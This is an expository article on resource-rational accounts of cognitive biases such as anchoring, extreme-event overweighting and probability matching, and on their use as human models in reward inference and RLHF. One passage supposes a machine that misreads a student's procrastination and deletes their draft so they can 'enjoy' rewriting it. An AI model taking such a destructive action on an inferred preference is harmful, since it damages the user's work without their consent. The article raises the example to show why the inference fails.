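# Resource-rational explanations of cognitive biases as models of people in reward inference

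## What is a cognitive bias, and why does reward inference need a model of human error?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment or choice from a stated norm, such as the rules of probability. Averaging many people's answers to the same question cancels out random errors but not a bias, which pushes answers in one direction. Psychologists have documented many biases since the early 1970s. More recently, some cognitive scientists have argued that many of them are close to the best a mind can do with limited time and computation.

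That reinterpretation may be useful in reward inference, which uses a person's choices, actions or feedback to estimate what they want. A machine that does this has to assume something about how people err, because a mistake and a preference can produce the same behavior.

### Norms for belief and choice

A judgment or decision is an error only relative to some standard, usually logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) call violations of these standards cognitive biases in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*.

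For beliefs, the standard is probability theory in its Bayesian form. On this view a belief about an unknown quantity is a probability distribution: a spread of possible values, with a weight on each. Someone who wonders what percentage of United Nations members are African countries might put most of the weight between 20 and 40 and a little on 60. Evidence then shifts the weights according to Bayes' rule:

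$$P(\text{value} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{value}) \times P(\text{value})$$

Evidence shifts weight from values that made it unlikely to values that made it likely. If the evidence was equally likely whatever the true value, the weights should not change.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with this kind of worthless evidence. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Under Bayes' rule, the wheel's number should not have affected the estimates. Paying people for accuracy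 did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman called it anchoring, meaning that people's estimates stay too close to the starting point, even an arbitrary one.

Availability is a different shortcut, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with a study in which people heard lists of well-known men and women and judged whether each list held more men or more women. The men were more famous on some lists and the women on others, and each time listeners thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. The shortcut is usually sensible because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency, here fame, makes an example memorable.

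For choices, the standard is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned, and the expected utility of an action is the average over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

A person who meets the norm picks the action for which this sum is highest.

Overweighting extreme events is a cognitive bias. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) had students choose repeatedly between pictures of doors that paid out points, learning the payoffs by experience. In the low-value pair, one door always paid 20 and the other paid 0 or 40. In the high-value pair, one door always paid 60 and the other paid 40 or 80. At even odds, the two doors in a pair have the same expected value (half of 0 plus half of 40 is 20), so someone who only wants points has no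 reason to gamble more in one pair than in the other. Yet by the end, the group whose odds stayed even throughout chose the risky door 20 percentage points more often in the high-value pair. People chose as if the 80 and the 0 came up more often than they did.

"Extreme" here means the best or worst outcome in the setting, as defined in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023). It does not mean rare, and people tend to give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn from experience.

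People's preference for the same gamble changes with the other outcomes in the task, which no fixed utility for points can explain. Ludvig and colleagues note from earlier work that people offered 20 points for sure or a gamble on 10 or 30 avoid the gamble more when the other outcomes are higher, which makes 10 a low extreme, than when they are lower, which makes 30 a high extreme. This counts against the explanation that the students made no mistake and simply valued points more near the top of the scale.

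### Working backwards from behavior

Reward inference works backwards from people's choices to what they want, whereas expected utility theory starts with wants and beliefs and derives a choice. In machine learning, "reward" means a numerical score of how good a state or action is, and it plays the role of utility. Reward inference from sequences of actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. It is useful because writing down a reward for cleaning a table or driving politely is harder than observing people who do these things well. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Developers train chatbots partly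 with a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a system fits a reward score to the comparisons.

Bayes' rule shows where the assumption about people comes in:

$$P(\text{want} \mid \text{behavior}) \propto P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{want}) \times P(\text{want})$$

The first term on the right is the human model, the learning system's assumption about how a person's wants and beliefs produce behavior. Without this assumption, the system cannot infer what the person wants from what they do.

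An example from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how the preferences a machine infers depend on its model of human error. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A machine that assumes people get what they want would have to conclude that the student prefers to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. If the machine's human model includes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, it concludes that the student wanted to submit on time and misjudged the work. If the machine instead models people as overvaluing immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues add that nobody would want such a machine to delete the draft so that the student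 could enjoy rewriting it.

It is tempting to think that more observation would settle the matter. By itself it won't. Shah and colleagues restate a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, for any reward one cares to propose, some decision procedure turns that reward into exactly the behavior observed. The most unsettling version is the mirror image: a person who perfectly pursues a goal acts just like a person who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst available option. Hardly anyone believes the second description, but the reason for rejecting it comes from what we already assume about people. The actions are the same. (Even with a flawless decision-maker some ambiguity remains. Rawat and Rust describe families of reward functions that all lead to the same behavior in one environment and come apart only when the environment changes.)

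### The Boltzmann model

Most reward inference relies on one human model, which takes its name from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics. It makes better options exponentially more likely. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it in essentially this form:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(a))$$

Here $U(a)$ is the expected utility of option $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. If two options differ by one unit of utility, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 2$.

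The model is appealing because a single parameter, $\beta$, covers everything from random to perfect choices, and because it makes errors that lose more reward less likely. Economists also arrived at the same choice formula independently. In learning from human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends on $\beta$ times the difference in their rewards, and developers typically use the same $\beta$ for every annotator and comparison.

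A Boltzmann model cannot represent errors that consistently favor a worse option. For any positive $\beta$, it assumes that a person is more likely to choose the better option. A system that uses the model to infer preferences must therefore conclude that the option a person picks most often is the one they like best, and more data only makes the system more certain. Suppose physicians comparing a chatbot's answers anchor on a first diagnosis of asthma and discount later signs of heart failure. They will keep preferring the asthma answer, and the system can only interpret this as evidence that the asthma answer is better.

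In the door example, if utility is points, the two doors in each pair are equally good, so the model predicts a 50:50 split in both pairs at every value of $\beta$ and cannot account for more gambling in the high-value pair. The system can fit the data only by inferring that the person likes risk at high stakes but not at low ones, and this supposed preference will mispredict their choices once someone changes the other doors.

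The model also cannot represent an error that repeats. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A for four days. If the system already knows that the commuter wants the shortest route, the standard model still predicts B for day five with high confidence, because it treats each day's error as independent. With only routes A and B, B better by one unit, and $\beta = 2$, four A's in a row have a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Lowering $\beta$ to zero raises this only to 1 in 16, and each further day on route A halves it again. A system that can revise its guess about the reward can more easily explain the choices by inferring that the commuter likes route A. That may be right, but the commuter may equally be following a habit, which the model cannot represent.

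Both papers offer repairs, but neither explains why people err in the particular ways they do. The standard model draws a new error at each step. Laidlaw and Dragan instead draw a person's whole pattern of behavior once, so a detour yesterday predicts a detour tomorrow. This accounts for repeated errors, but it gives no reason to expect one bad habit over another that loses the same amount of reward. Horter and colleagues use a language model to flag comparisons that look biased, then lower $\beta$ for those comparisons. The flagged comparisons count for less, but they still count in favor of whatever the annotator chose.

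### A list of biases, or a common source for them

The obvious way to account for biases is a bias catalog, a human model that starts from a rational agent and adds separately specified biases. Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning for people who overvalue immediate rewards, are sensitive to risk, or have false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Each bias in the catalog can be based on direct experimental evidence, and an engineer can see exactly what the model assumes.

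Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any catalog of biases depends on what is currently known about human rationality, and that a missing bias can lead to false inferences about what people want. The biases in a catalog can also interact. For example, people underweight rare outcomes and overweight extreme ones, and a plane crash is both rare and extreme. When Mason and colleagues made the rare outcome in a gamble the most extreme one as well, people still underweighted it, but less. A catalog with separate entries for rarity and extremity therefore needs a further rule for combining them.

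Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data along with their wants, instead of listing the biases in advance. They used a neural network in place of a fixed human model. Avoiding a wrong assumption about people helped somewhat, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner did more harm. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, such systems would need something between a fully learned model and a fully specified one.

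A single model that derives the biases from limits on computation is a candidate for that middle ground. Another demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman suggests how such a model might work. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards by too little. The anchor is then the partial product a student had reached when time ran out, and it is not obvious what else a student with five seconds should have done.

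One can specify which mental steps a person has available and how much time and computation each takes, work out the best procedure under those limits, and see whether anchoring follows, rather than adding anchoring to a rational agent as a defect. Such a procedure is resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and computation, weighing the quality of the result against the thinking required. Lieder and colleagues take the same approach to extreme events. Someone who can picture only a few possible outcomes will often decide better if the extreme ones are especially likely to be among them, even though the resulting estimate is biased.

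Resource-rational explanations are appealing for reward inference because people's cognitive limits narrow down which errors are plausible before the machine has seen any behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may help with the mirror-image problem, and that it gives a reason to put more weight on decisions people made after longer thought. Accounting for these limits can also change how a machine interprets a single action. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who can attend to only some of the objects on the road and may not consider a patch of ice. If the machine assumes that the driver considered everything, crossing the ice looks like indifference to sliding into a parked car, but if it allows for limited attention, another possible explanation is that the driver didn't consider the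 ice.

This approach will work only if two things are true. First, anchoring, the overweighting of extremes and the other biases it derives must have the size and pattern in people that an efficient use of limited resources would produce. Second, a model built this way must help a machine learn what people want. Either could be true without the other. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming a Boltzmann model badly damaged reward inference when the person had some other bias, but in many cases a model with the right type of bias and the wrong strength did much better. A human model may therefore be useful even if it is not accurate. It may also predict people's choices accurately without showing which of several possible preferences produced them.

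## What does it mean to derive a bias from limited computation?

Before we can call anchoring close to the best a mind can do, we need a standard for the best. We can't get that standard from expected utility theory, because it assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage noticed this problem in the 1960s. To comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted to allow for the cost of thinking but suspected that doing so would lead to paradox.

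### From satisficing to the best program

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, proposed a rule he called satisficing, which is simpler than maximizing expected utility. A person who satisfices looks through the options in turn and takes the first that meets a preset standard, the aspiration level. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least five dollars and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between 5.50 and 9.75 dollars, that person can take it without looking at the other five. The rule requires little computation, but it does not explain why the standard should be five dollars rather than eight, or why a person should search in this way at all.

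In 1990, the psychologist John R. Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis, which starts from the environment rather than from the mind's computational limits. As Anderson (2025) describes it in *Rational Analysis*, the researcher assumes that a mental ability is well adapted to its environment, works out the best possible behavior there, and checks whether people behave that way. For example, Anderson and Schooler treated each word in a New York Times headline as a demand on the reader's memory. These demands followed a pattern similar to the one Anderson's model of memory assumed, and that pattern predicted the general shape of several effects in human memory. Because Anderson deliberately assumed as little as possible about computation, rational analysis can explain a bias by a mismatch between the laboratory and everyday life, but, as Lieder and Griffiths point out, it cannot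 explain a bias that comes from limited resources.

An obvious repair is to subtract the cost of thinking from the value of each decision, as the mathematician I. J. Good proposed. But deciding how long to think also takes thought. In 1995 two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, found a way around this regress. They observed that working out the best way to deliberate about a choice is often harder than the choice, so they compared whole programs instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run does better on average:

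$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments it may face. $V$ is the value of what the program does, averaged over those environments and weighted by their probability.

Chess shows why bounded optimality is useful. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time first. Yet among all the programs that fit on a given computer, at least one must score at least as well as every other under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal even if nobody knows which one it is, and the computer can run it without first working out that it is the best.

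In one simple case, a machine has several rules for choosing an action. Rule $i$ takes time $t_i$ and gives an answer of quality $q_i$, and each unit of time reduces the answer's value by $c$. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program just runs the rule with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. A quick, mediocre rule is therefore better than a slow, good one whenever $c$ times the time it saves is greater than the quality it loses.

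### The definition for people

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to the brain. They begin with a whole lifetime, in which the world keeps changing while a person thinks, and then divide it into separate judgments and decisions. For one such episode, the resource-rational heuristic is

$$h^\star(s_0, B, E) = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \; \mathbb{E}_{P(\text{result} \mid s_0, h, E, B)}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{t_h, \rho, \lambda \mid h, s_0, B, E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)\big]$$

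The symbols mean the following:

- $h$ is a heuristic, here any procedure for reaching a judgment or decision, and $h^\star$ is the best one.
- $B$ is the person's brain, and $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that this brain can carry out.
- $s_0$ is the starting point. It consists of what the person has observed about the situation, $o$, and what they already believe, $b_0$.
- $E$ is the environment. The double-struck $\mathbb{E}$ is something else, an average over what might happen, and its subscript gives the quantities that vary.
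- The result is the judgment, decision or change of belief that the heuristic produces. $P$ is the probability of each result, and $u$ is the result's utility.
- $t_h$ is how long the heuristic takes, $\rho$ is the amount of mental resources it uses or ties up in the meantime, and $\lambda$ is what one unit of those resources could earn elsewhere per unit of time. In the simplest case the cost is these three multiplied together.

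The formula has the same form as the machine's $q_i - c\,t_i$ but applies to a brain. It includes a cost term because a person who spends a minute on one decision has a minute less for the rest. Lieder and Griffiths also give a less demanding version. Because nobody knows the true environment in full, this version averages over the environments that remain possible given what a person has been able to learn and whatever evolution has built in.

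The definition has much in common with ecological rationality, the research program of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who also holds that simple heuristics serve people well. Hahn (2026) explains in *Human Rationality in Research* that, in this program, a heuristic's success depends on the environment, so any analysis of it has to describe the environment. Lieder and Griffiths accept this. But Gigerenzer and others in that tradition identified candidate heuristics and asked where each one works, whereas Lieder and Griffiths want to start from a list of mental operations, with the time and effort each one takes, and calculate which heuristic is best.

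The two programs can also give different reasons for thinking less. Gigerenzer's group compared linear regression, which calculates the best-fitting weight for each piece of evidence, with tallying, which just counts the pieces for and against. With small samples, tallying predicted new cases better. Someone with unlimited time should still tally there, because weights calculated from little data partly fit chance. In a typical resource-rational account of a bias, more thinking would improve the answer, and the person stops only because the improvement is not worth the price. (Lieder and Griffiths's formula has room for both. Where tallying is quicker and more accurate, it wins on both terms.)

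### The five steps and the modeler's choices

Lieder and Griffiths turn the definition into a method, resource-rational analysis, which has five steps:

1. Describe a mental ability as a problem, and state the ideal solution.
2. Propose the kind of procedure the mind might use to approximate that solution, what the operations cost, and how much a better approximation is worth.
3. Find the procedure that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
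4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where the two differ, revise the problem or the assumed operations and go round again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Only the third step is pure calculation. Before that, the modeler has to choose a goal, an environment, a set of operations and their costs. For the students who had five seconds to estimate a product of eight numbers, a modeler might assume that they want the smallest possible error, usually meet products of a certain size, can multiply two numbers or scale up a guess, and need about a second for each operation. The best procedure under those assumptions may well stop short of the right answer. If the modeler instead assumed that students can multiply all eight numbers in one operation, the model would not predict anchoring.

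Modelers have particular freedom in choosing which costs to include. Lieder and Griffiths mention the price of information, the time it takes to gather, the effort of paying attention and the effort of overriding a habit. Gershman and coauthors (2021) measure mental resources with information theory, and argue that the best use of them can produce perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices. This could explain why the commuter kept taking route A, and a modeler who counted only time as a cost might have missed this explanation.

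A modeler with this many choices could keep adjusting them until almost any behavior looked optimal. Lieder and Griffiths want evidence about the mind's limits to constrain these choices. They also accept that an analysis may conclude that people still fall well short of the model, provided the modeler has made a reasonable attempt to get the limits right. They see resource rationality chiefly as a way to generate precise models, and they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

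Researchers originally did the third step mostly by hand. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, developed a way to do it by computer. For choices among several risky options, the program found a heuristic that nobody had described before and that people appear to use very often. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) covers the approach at book length and includes a chapter on discovering strategies.

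### Who does the optimizing?

According to Lieder and Griffiths, evolution, childhood development and a lifetime of learning have already mostly solved that formula, so a person facing a decision can usually apply the resulting simple rule without solving the formula themselves. Solving it before each gamble would mean searching through every heuristic a brain can run, which would take far more thought than the gamble deserves.

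Lieder and Griffiths contrast this with the economist George Stigler's theory of shopping around, in which consumers weigh the time spent gathering prices against the money it saves. Finding the best behavior in Stigler's sense would generally require shoppers to solve an optimization problem in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths also count that mental work against a strategy, so by their calculation, a simple heuristic will almost always be better than optimizing.

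This answer relies on evolution and learning, which have limits of their own. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and that the outcome will not be perfect. Lieder's thesis estimates that human decisions are, on average, at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. People can also fall short by deliberating too long. When they judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, they gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most, according to work by Holmes and Cohen that Lieder and Griffiths cite.

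A rule that evolution or learning has fixed in advance has to serve for many situations, so it makes sense to judge it on its average performance. Judging it case by case would also make the standard useless, because the best conceivable procedure for any single question is to give the correct answer without thinking, and some procedure does that by luck. The benefit of thinking becomes clear only over a range of questions. One wrong answer, or even a predictable run of them in an experiment, therefore does not show that the rule behind them is bad. In the study with the famous names, for instance, the experimenters had composed lists on which a usually sensible shortcut fails. But this defense of the shortcut depends on a claim about what most lists are like, and the modeler chooses which environment to assume.

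### One mental sample or three?

Under this definition, an error can be good policy. Suppose someone makes a long series of choices between two options, such as whether the bridge or the tunnel will be quicker, and earns one point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Each time, one option has a 0.7 probability of being right given everything the person knows, but which option that is changes from choice to choice.

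Someone who could survey all this knowledge at once would always pick the more probable option and be right 70% of the time. Suppose, however, that the only available operation is to bring to mind one way things might turn out, such as a particular pattern of traffic, and see which option wins. This is a mental sample: a random draw that favors the better option with probability 0.7. A person who decides by one sample picks the better option 70% of the time and the worse one 30% of the time, and is right with probability

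$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

With three samples and a majority vote, the person picks the option more likely to be right 78.4% of the time and is actually right 61.4% of the time. Taking more samples raises both percentages, but by less and less.

Now add time. Let one sample take one unit, and let acting on the decision and getting to the next one take either 10 units or 100. Dividing the chance of being right by the total time gives the points earned per unit:

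| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Points per unit, acting takes 10 | Points per unit, acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50.0% | 0.0500 | 0.00500 |
| 1 | 58.0% | **0.0527** | 0.00574 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.0472 | 0.00596 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 0.0423 | 0.00605 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 0.0382 | **0.00607** |
| 9 | 66.0% | 0.0348 | 0.00606 |

When acting takes as long as drawing 10 samples, drawing one sample is best, and drawing three is worse than guessing at random. When acting takes as long as drawing 100 samples, three samples are better than one, and seven are better than three.

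The switch happens because $\lambda$, the value of a unit of time, differs between the two tasks. It equals what the person could earn with that time elsewhere, which is the best rate in the column. In the faster task that is 0.0527 points. Going from one sample to three raises the chance of being right by 0.034 but takes two more units of time, worth 0.105 points, so the extra samples aren't worth taking. In the slower task the same two units are worth only 0.012 points, so the extra samples are worth taking. The person's brain is the same in both tasks, but slower actions lower the value of a unit of time.

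The person who stops at one sample chooses each option about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. By the standard of expected utility, 30% of these choices are errors, yet stopping at one sample is the policy that earns the most under the assumed limits. To derive a bias from limited computation is to show that the error follows from the best procedure under those limits.

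But the conclusion depends on the goal. If each wrong answer loses a point and everything else stays the same, taking five samples becomes the best policy in the faster task, at 0.0180 points per unit compared with 0.0145 for one sample.

### How few samples are enough?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, studied this trade-off in general. They wanted to explain why people's guesses so often look like single draws from a distribution. When researchers told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked for its total baking time, the median answer was close to the ideal Bayesian one. But individual answers were scattered across the plausible baking times, with each time given about as often as it was probable, as if each person had considered only one or two possible cakes before answering.

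Vul and colleagues assumed in their main calculation for two-way choices that people do not know in advance how clear-cut a decision will be, so they averaged over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1, treating each as equally likely. On average, a person who takes one sample chooses correctly 67% of the time, a person who takes three samples 70%, and a person who knows the probabilities exactly 75%, so most of the benefit of thinking comes from the first sample.

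If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, they find that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than 10 times as long as sampling. If wrong answers carry no penalty, they report that sampling is not worthwhile until acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. Their stated assumptions imply a threshold of three times as long. One sample is right two-thirds of the time and a guess half the time, so if acting takes $r$ times as long as sampling, one sample is better than a guess only if $\tfrac{2}{3}/(r+1)$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}/r$. Allowing people to stop early when their samples agree barely changes the number they should draw. More options justify more samples, up to 75 with 32 options when sampling is fastest relative to acting, but one sample remains best over a wide range of relative sampling times.

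This argument depends on how long a mental sample takes, which nobody has measured directly. Vul and colleagues think a ratio near 10 is reasonable for most experiments, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation. They also assume that samples are independent draws from exactly the right distribution, and they concede that producing even one could take a lot of slow reasoning. They don't claim that people always rely on so few samples, since people seem to use many more, or the whole distribution, for graded judgments such as how similar two things are.

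Their calculation also treats all correct answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. In Russian roulette, someone who imagines a single outcome will overlook the bullet five times out of six. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could protect themselves by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu later worked out a similar account of extreme events in detail.

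If people weigh samples against time, they should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 published experiments on probability matching. For each experiment, they calculated how much a participant would gain by always choosing the better option instead of matching, and estimated the number of samples from how consistently participants chose that option. The correlation between the gain and the estimated number of samples was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

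This is weaker support than it looks. Participants in these experiments could see how often each option had been rewarded, so sticking with the better one would have taken less thought than drawing a new sample every time, and earned more. The Boltzmann model also predicts the correlation without assuming that people draw samples, because it makes errors rarer when they lose more reward, even if $\beta$ stays fixed.

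The two models are in fact closely related. Suppose a person keeps sampling until one option is ahead by $T$ samples. If $p$ is the probability that a sample favors the better option, the person ends up choosing that option with probability

$$\frac{p^T}{p^T + (1-p)^T}$$

This is exactly the Boltzmann formula, with the logarithm of each option's probability of being right as its utility and $T$ in place of $\beta$. The sampling account also gives a reason for $\beta$ to take a particular value. It should be higher when delay matters less or mistakes matter more. But as long as the samples are fair, the sampling account, like the Boltzmann model, cannot produce errors that consistently favor a worse option.

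An error of that kind requires some further limit on the mind. For example, people may be unable to draw independent samples and have to reach each new guess by adjusting the previous one. If they stop early to save time, their answer will still be close to where they started.

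## Why do estimates stay close to an anchor?

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2017) presents a model of anchoring in which people can reach a new guess only by changing their last one. The model adds a definition of a single adjustment and a way to calculate how many adjustments are worth making.

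### A chain of small changes

Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may know that it is 100°C at sea level and lower on a mountain, without knowing the answer. The model represents this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible values, but assumes that the person cannot simply read off the most plausible one. They can only compare two candidate values at a time. Thinking starts at the anchor and repeats two operations:

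1. Propose a small random change to the current estimate, as likely to go up as down.
2. Compare the new value with the old one. If the new value is more plausible, adopt it. If it is less plausible, adopt it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities, and otherwise keep the old value.

In symbols, where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate after $t$ steps, $\delta$ is the proposed change and $K$ is what the person knows:

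$$P(\text{adopt}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\hat{x}_t + \delta \mid K)}{P(\hat{x}_t \mid K)}\right)$$

This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which statisticians use to sample from distributions that are too complicated to sample from directly. The rule accepts some less plausible values because otherwise the chain would get stuck at any value more plausible than those around it. A long enough chain visits each value in proportion to its probability, so the final estimate is a fair mental sample and no longer depends on the anchor. A short chain ends in a sample that still depends on the anchor, which would explain why people's answers are both scattered and biased.

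When people know less about a quantity, each step of adjustment moves their estimate less far from the anchor on average. Suppose someone's belief about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is a bell curve centered on 30, with a standard deviation of 10, and the wheel of fortune stops at 65. If the person considers changing the estimate to 60, they adopt the change because 60 is about five times as plausible as 65. If they consider 70, which is much less plausible, they adopt it only 15% of the time. When every proposed change is equally likely to be 5 points up or 5 points down, the first step moves the estimate an average of 2.1 points toward 30. If the person knows less and the standard deviation is 30, then 70 is 81% as plausible as 65, so the person often moves the wrong way and the average movement toward 30 falls to 0.5 points.

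### When to stop

For this procedure, each step shrinks an upper limit on the expected error by a constant factor, $r$. If the bias itself shrinks at that rate, the average estimate after $t$ steps is a weighted average of the anchor, $a$, and the center of the person's belief, $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}_t] \approx r^t a + (1 - r^t)\, m$$

The weight on the belief, $1 - r^t$, is the relative adjustment, the share of the distance from anchor to belief that the estimate covers. (Lieder and his coauthors write the formula with the correct value in place of $m$, which assumes that people's beliefs are right on average.) The medians of 25 and 45 in the wheel experiment fit this formula if people's estimates covered 64% of the distance from the anchor to a belief of about 34. Two unknowns can always fit two medians, so this only illustrates the formula.

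While the bias shrinks by smaller and smaller amounts, every step takes the same time. The best number of steps minimizes the sum of the two costs:

$$t^\star = \arg\min_t\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|x - \hat{x}_t| + \gamma t\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the true value and $\gamma$ is the time cost, the amount of error a person would accept to save one step.

Suppose each step removes a tenth of the remaining bias, so $r = 0.9$, and the person would accept half a point of error to save a step. Starting from 65 with a belief centered on 30, the first step removes 3.5 points of bias, the tenth 1.4, the nineteenth 0.53 and the twentieth 0.47. The twentieth step removes less than half a point, so the person should stop after 19, with an average estimate of 34.7. If the person would accept a full point of error to save a step, they should stop after 12, with an average estimate of 39.9. These calculations count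 only the error from the anchor. When Lieder and colleagues solved the full problem for bell-shaped beliefs, they also found that, for a wide range of values placed on time, the best stopping point comes long before the bias is gone.

If people could redo this calculation for every question, they would take more steps from a distant anchor than from a near one. They would stop once the next step gained less than $\gamma$, which would leave a bias of about $\gamma/(1-r)$, here 5 points, from any distant anchor. The model instead predicts that the bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance. This prediction requires people to fix the number of steps in advance, choosing a number that works well on average over the questions they meet. That assumption is sensible because a person who knew how far the anchor was from their belief would hardly need to adjust step by step.

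Lieder and colleagues' argument depends only on diminishing returns, which many other step-by-step methods also have, and they do not claim that the brain runs this particular algorithm. *Pause before action* (Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda, 2025) applied the model to the yes-or-no question of whether black squares fill more than half of a grid. The simulated people started near 50% and could take up to 150 steps. With a penalty for thinking, the best stopping point averaged step 23 for hard grids and step 28 for easy ones, compared with about 95 and 100 without it. How early the best point comes depends on the size of the penalty, which Shirasuna and colleagues chose.

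The model also takes the starting point as given, and a number spun on a wheel of fortune is hard to defend as a starting point. Lieder and colleagues suggest that starting from the number in the question may still be a good policy, because in ordinary conversation someone who asks whether a number is above or below 65 probably considers 65 a real possibility. Finding a better starting point also takes effort, as well as knowledge that an uncertain person lacks. But they leave open whether people choose their anchors well.

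### How well does the model fit earlier experiments?

To simulate published experiments, Lieder and colleagues asked other people online about the same quantities the participants had been asked about, and used the answers to estimate how uncertain people are about each one. For each experiment, they usually fitted an average step size and one penalty for time per condition. Together, these determine how far the simulated people adjust.

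Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people to estimate 15 quantities. They gave half the participants a low anchor and half a high one, set at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the estimates people make without an anchor. The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' median estimates, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0% if people ignore the anchor and 100% if their estimates move as far as the anchor does. It was 36% in the wheel experiment.

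The table compares the model with the data from this and other experiments. "Own" anchors are numbers that people come up with themselves, such as 100°C for the Everest question, and "given" anchors come from the experimenter.

| Experiment | Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given anchors, 15 quantities | Anchoring index | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| Own anchors, 19 questions | Relative adjustment | 81.0% | 80.6% |
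| Own anchors, while memorizing letters | Relative adjustment | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| Own anchors, no memory task | Relative adjustment | 101.4% | 102.1% |
| Given anchors, payment for accuracy | Drop in anchoring | 8% | 42% |
| Given anchors, participants told the right direction | Drop in anchoring | 18.8% | 13.7% |

The close averages in the first two rows are weak evidence, because Lieder and colleagues chose the parameters to match those same data. The model's predictions of differences between questions are stronger evidence, because it uses the same two parameters for every question. The correlation between predicted and observed anchoring was 0.62 across the 15 quantities and 0.61 across the 19 questions, so the model explains just over a third of the variation. Uncertainty accounts for part of this correlation. Jacowitz and Kahneman's participants anchored more on quantities they felt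 less sure about, and in the model each adjustment step achieves less when a person is uncertain.

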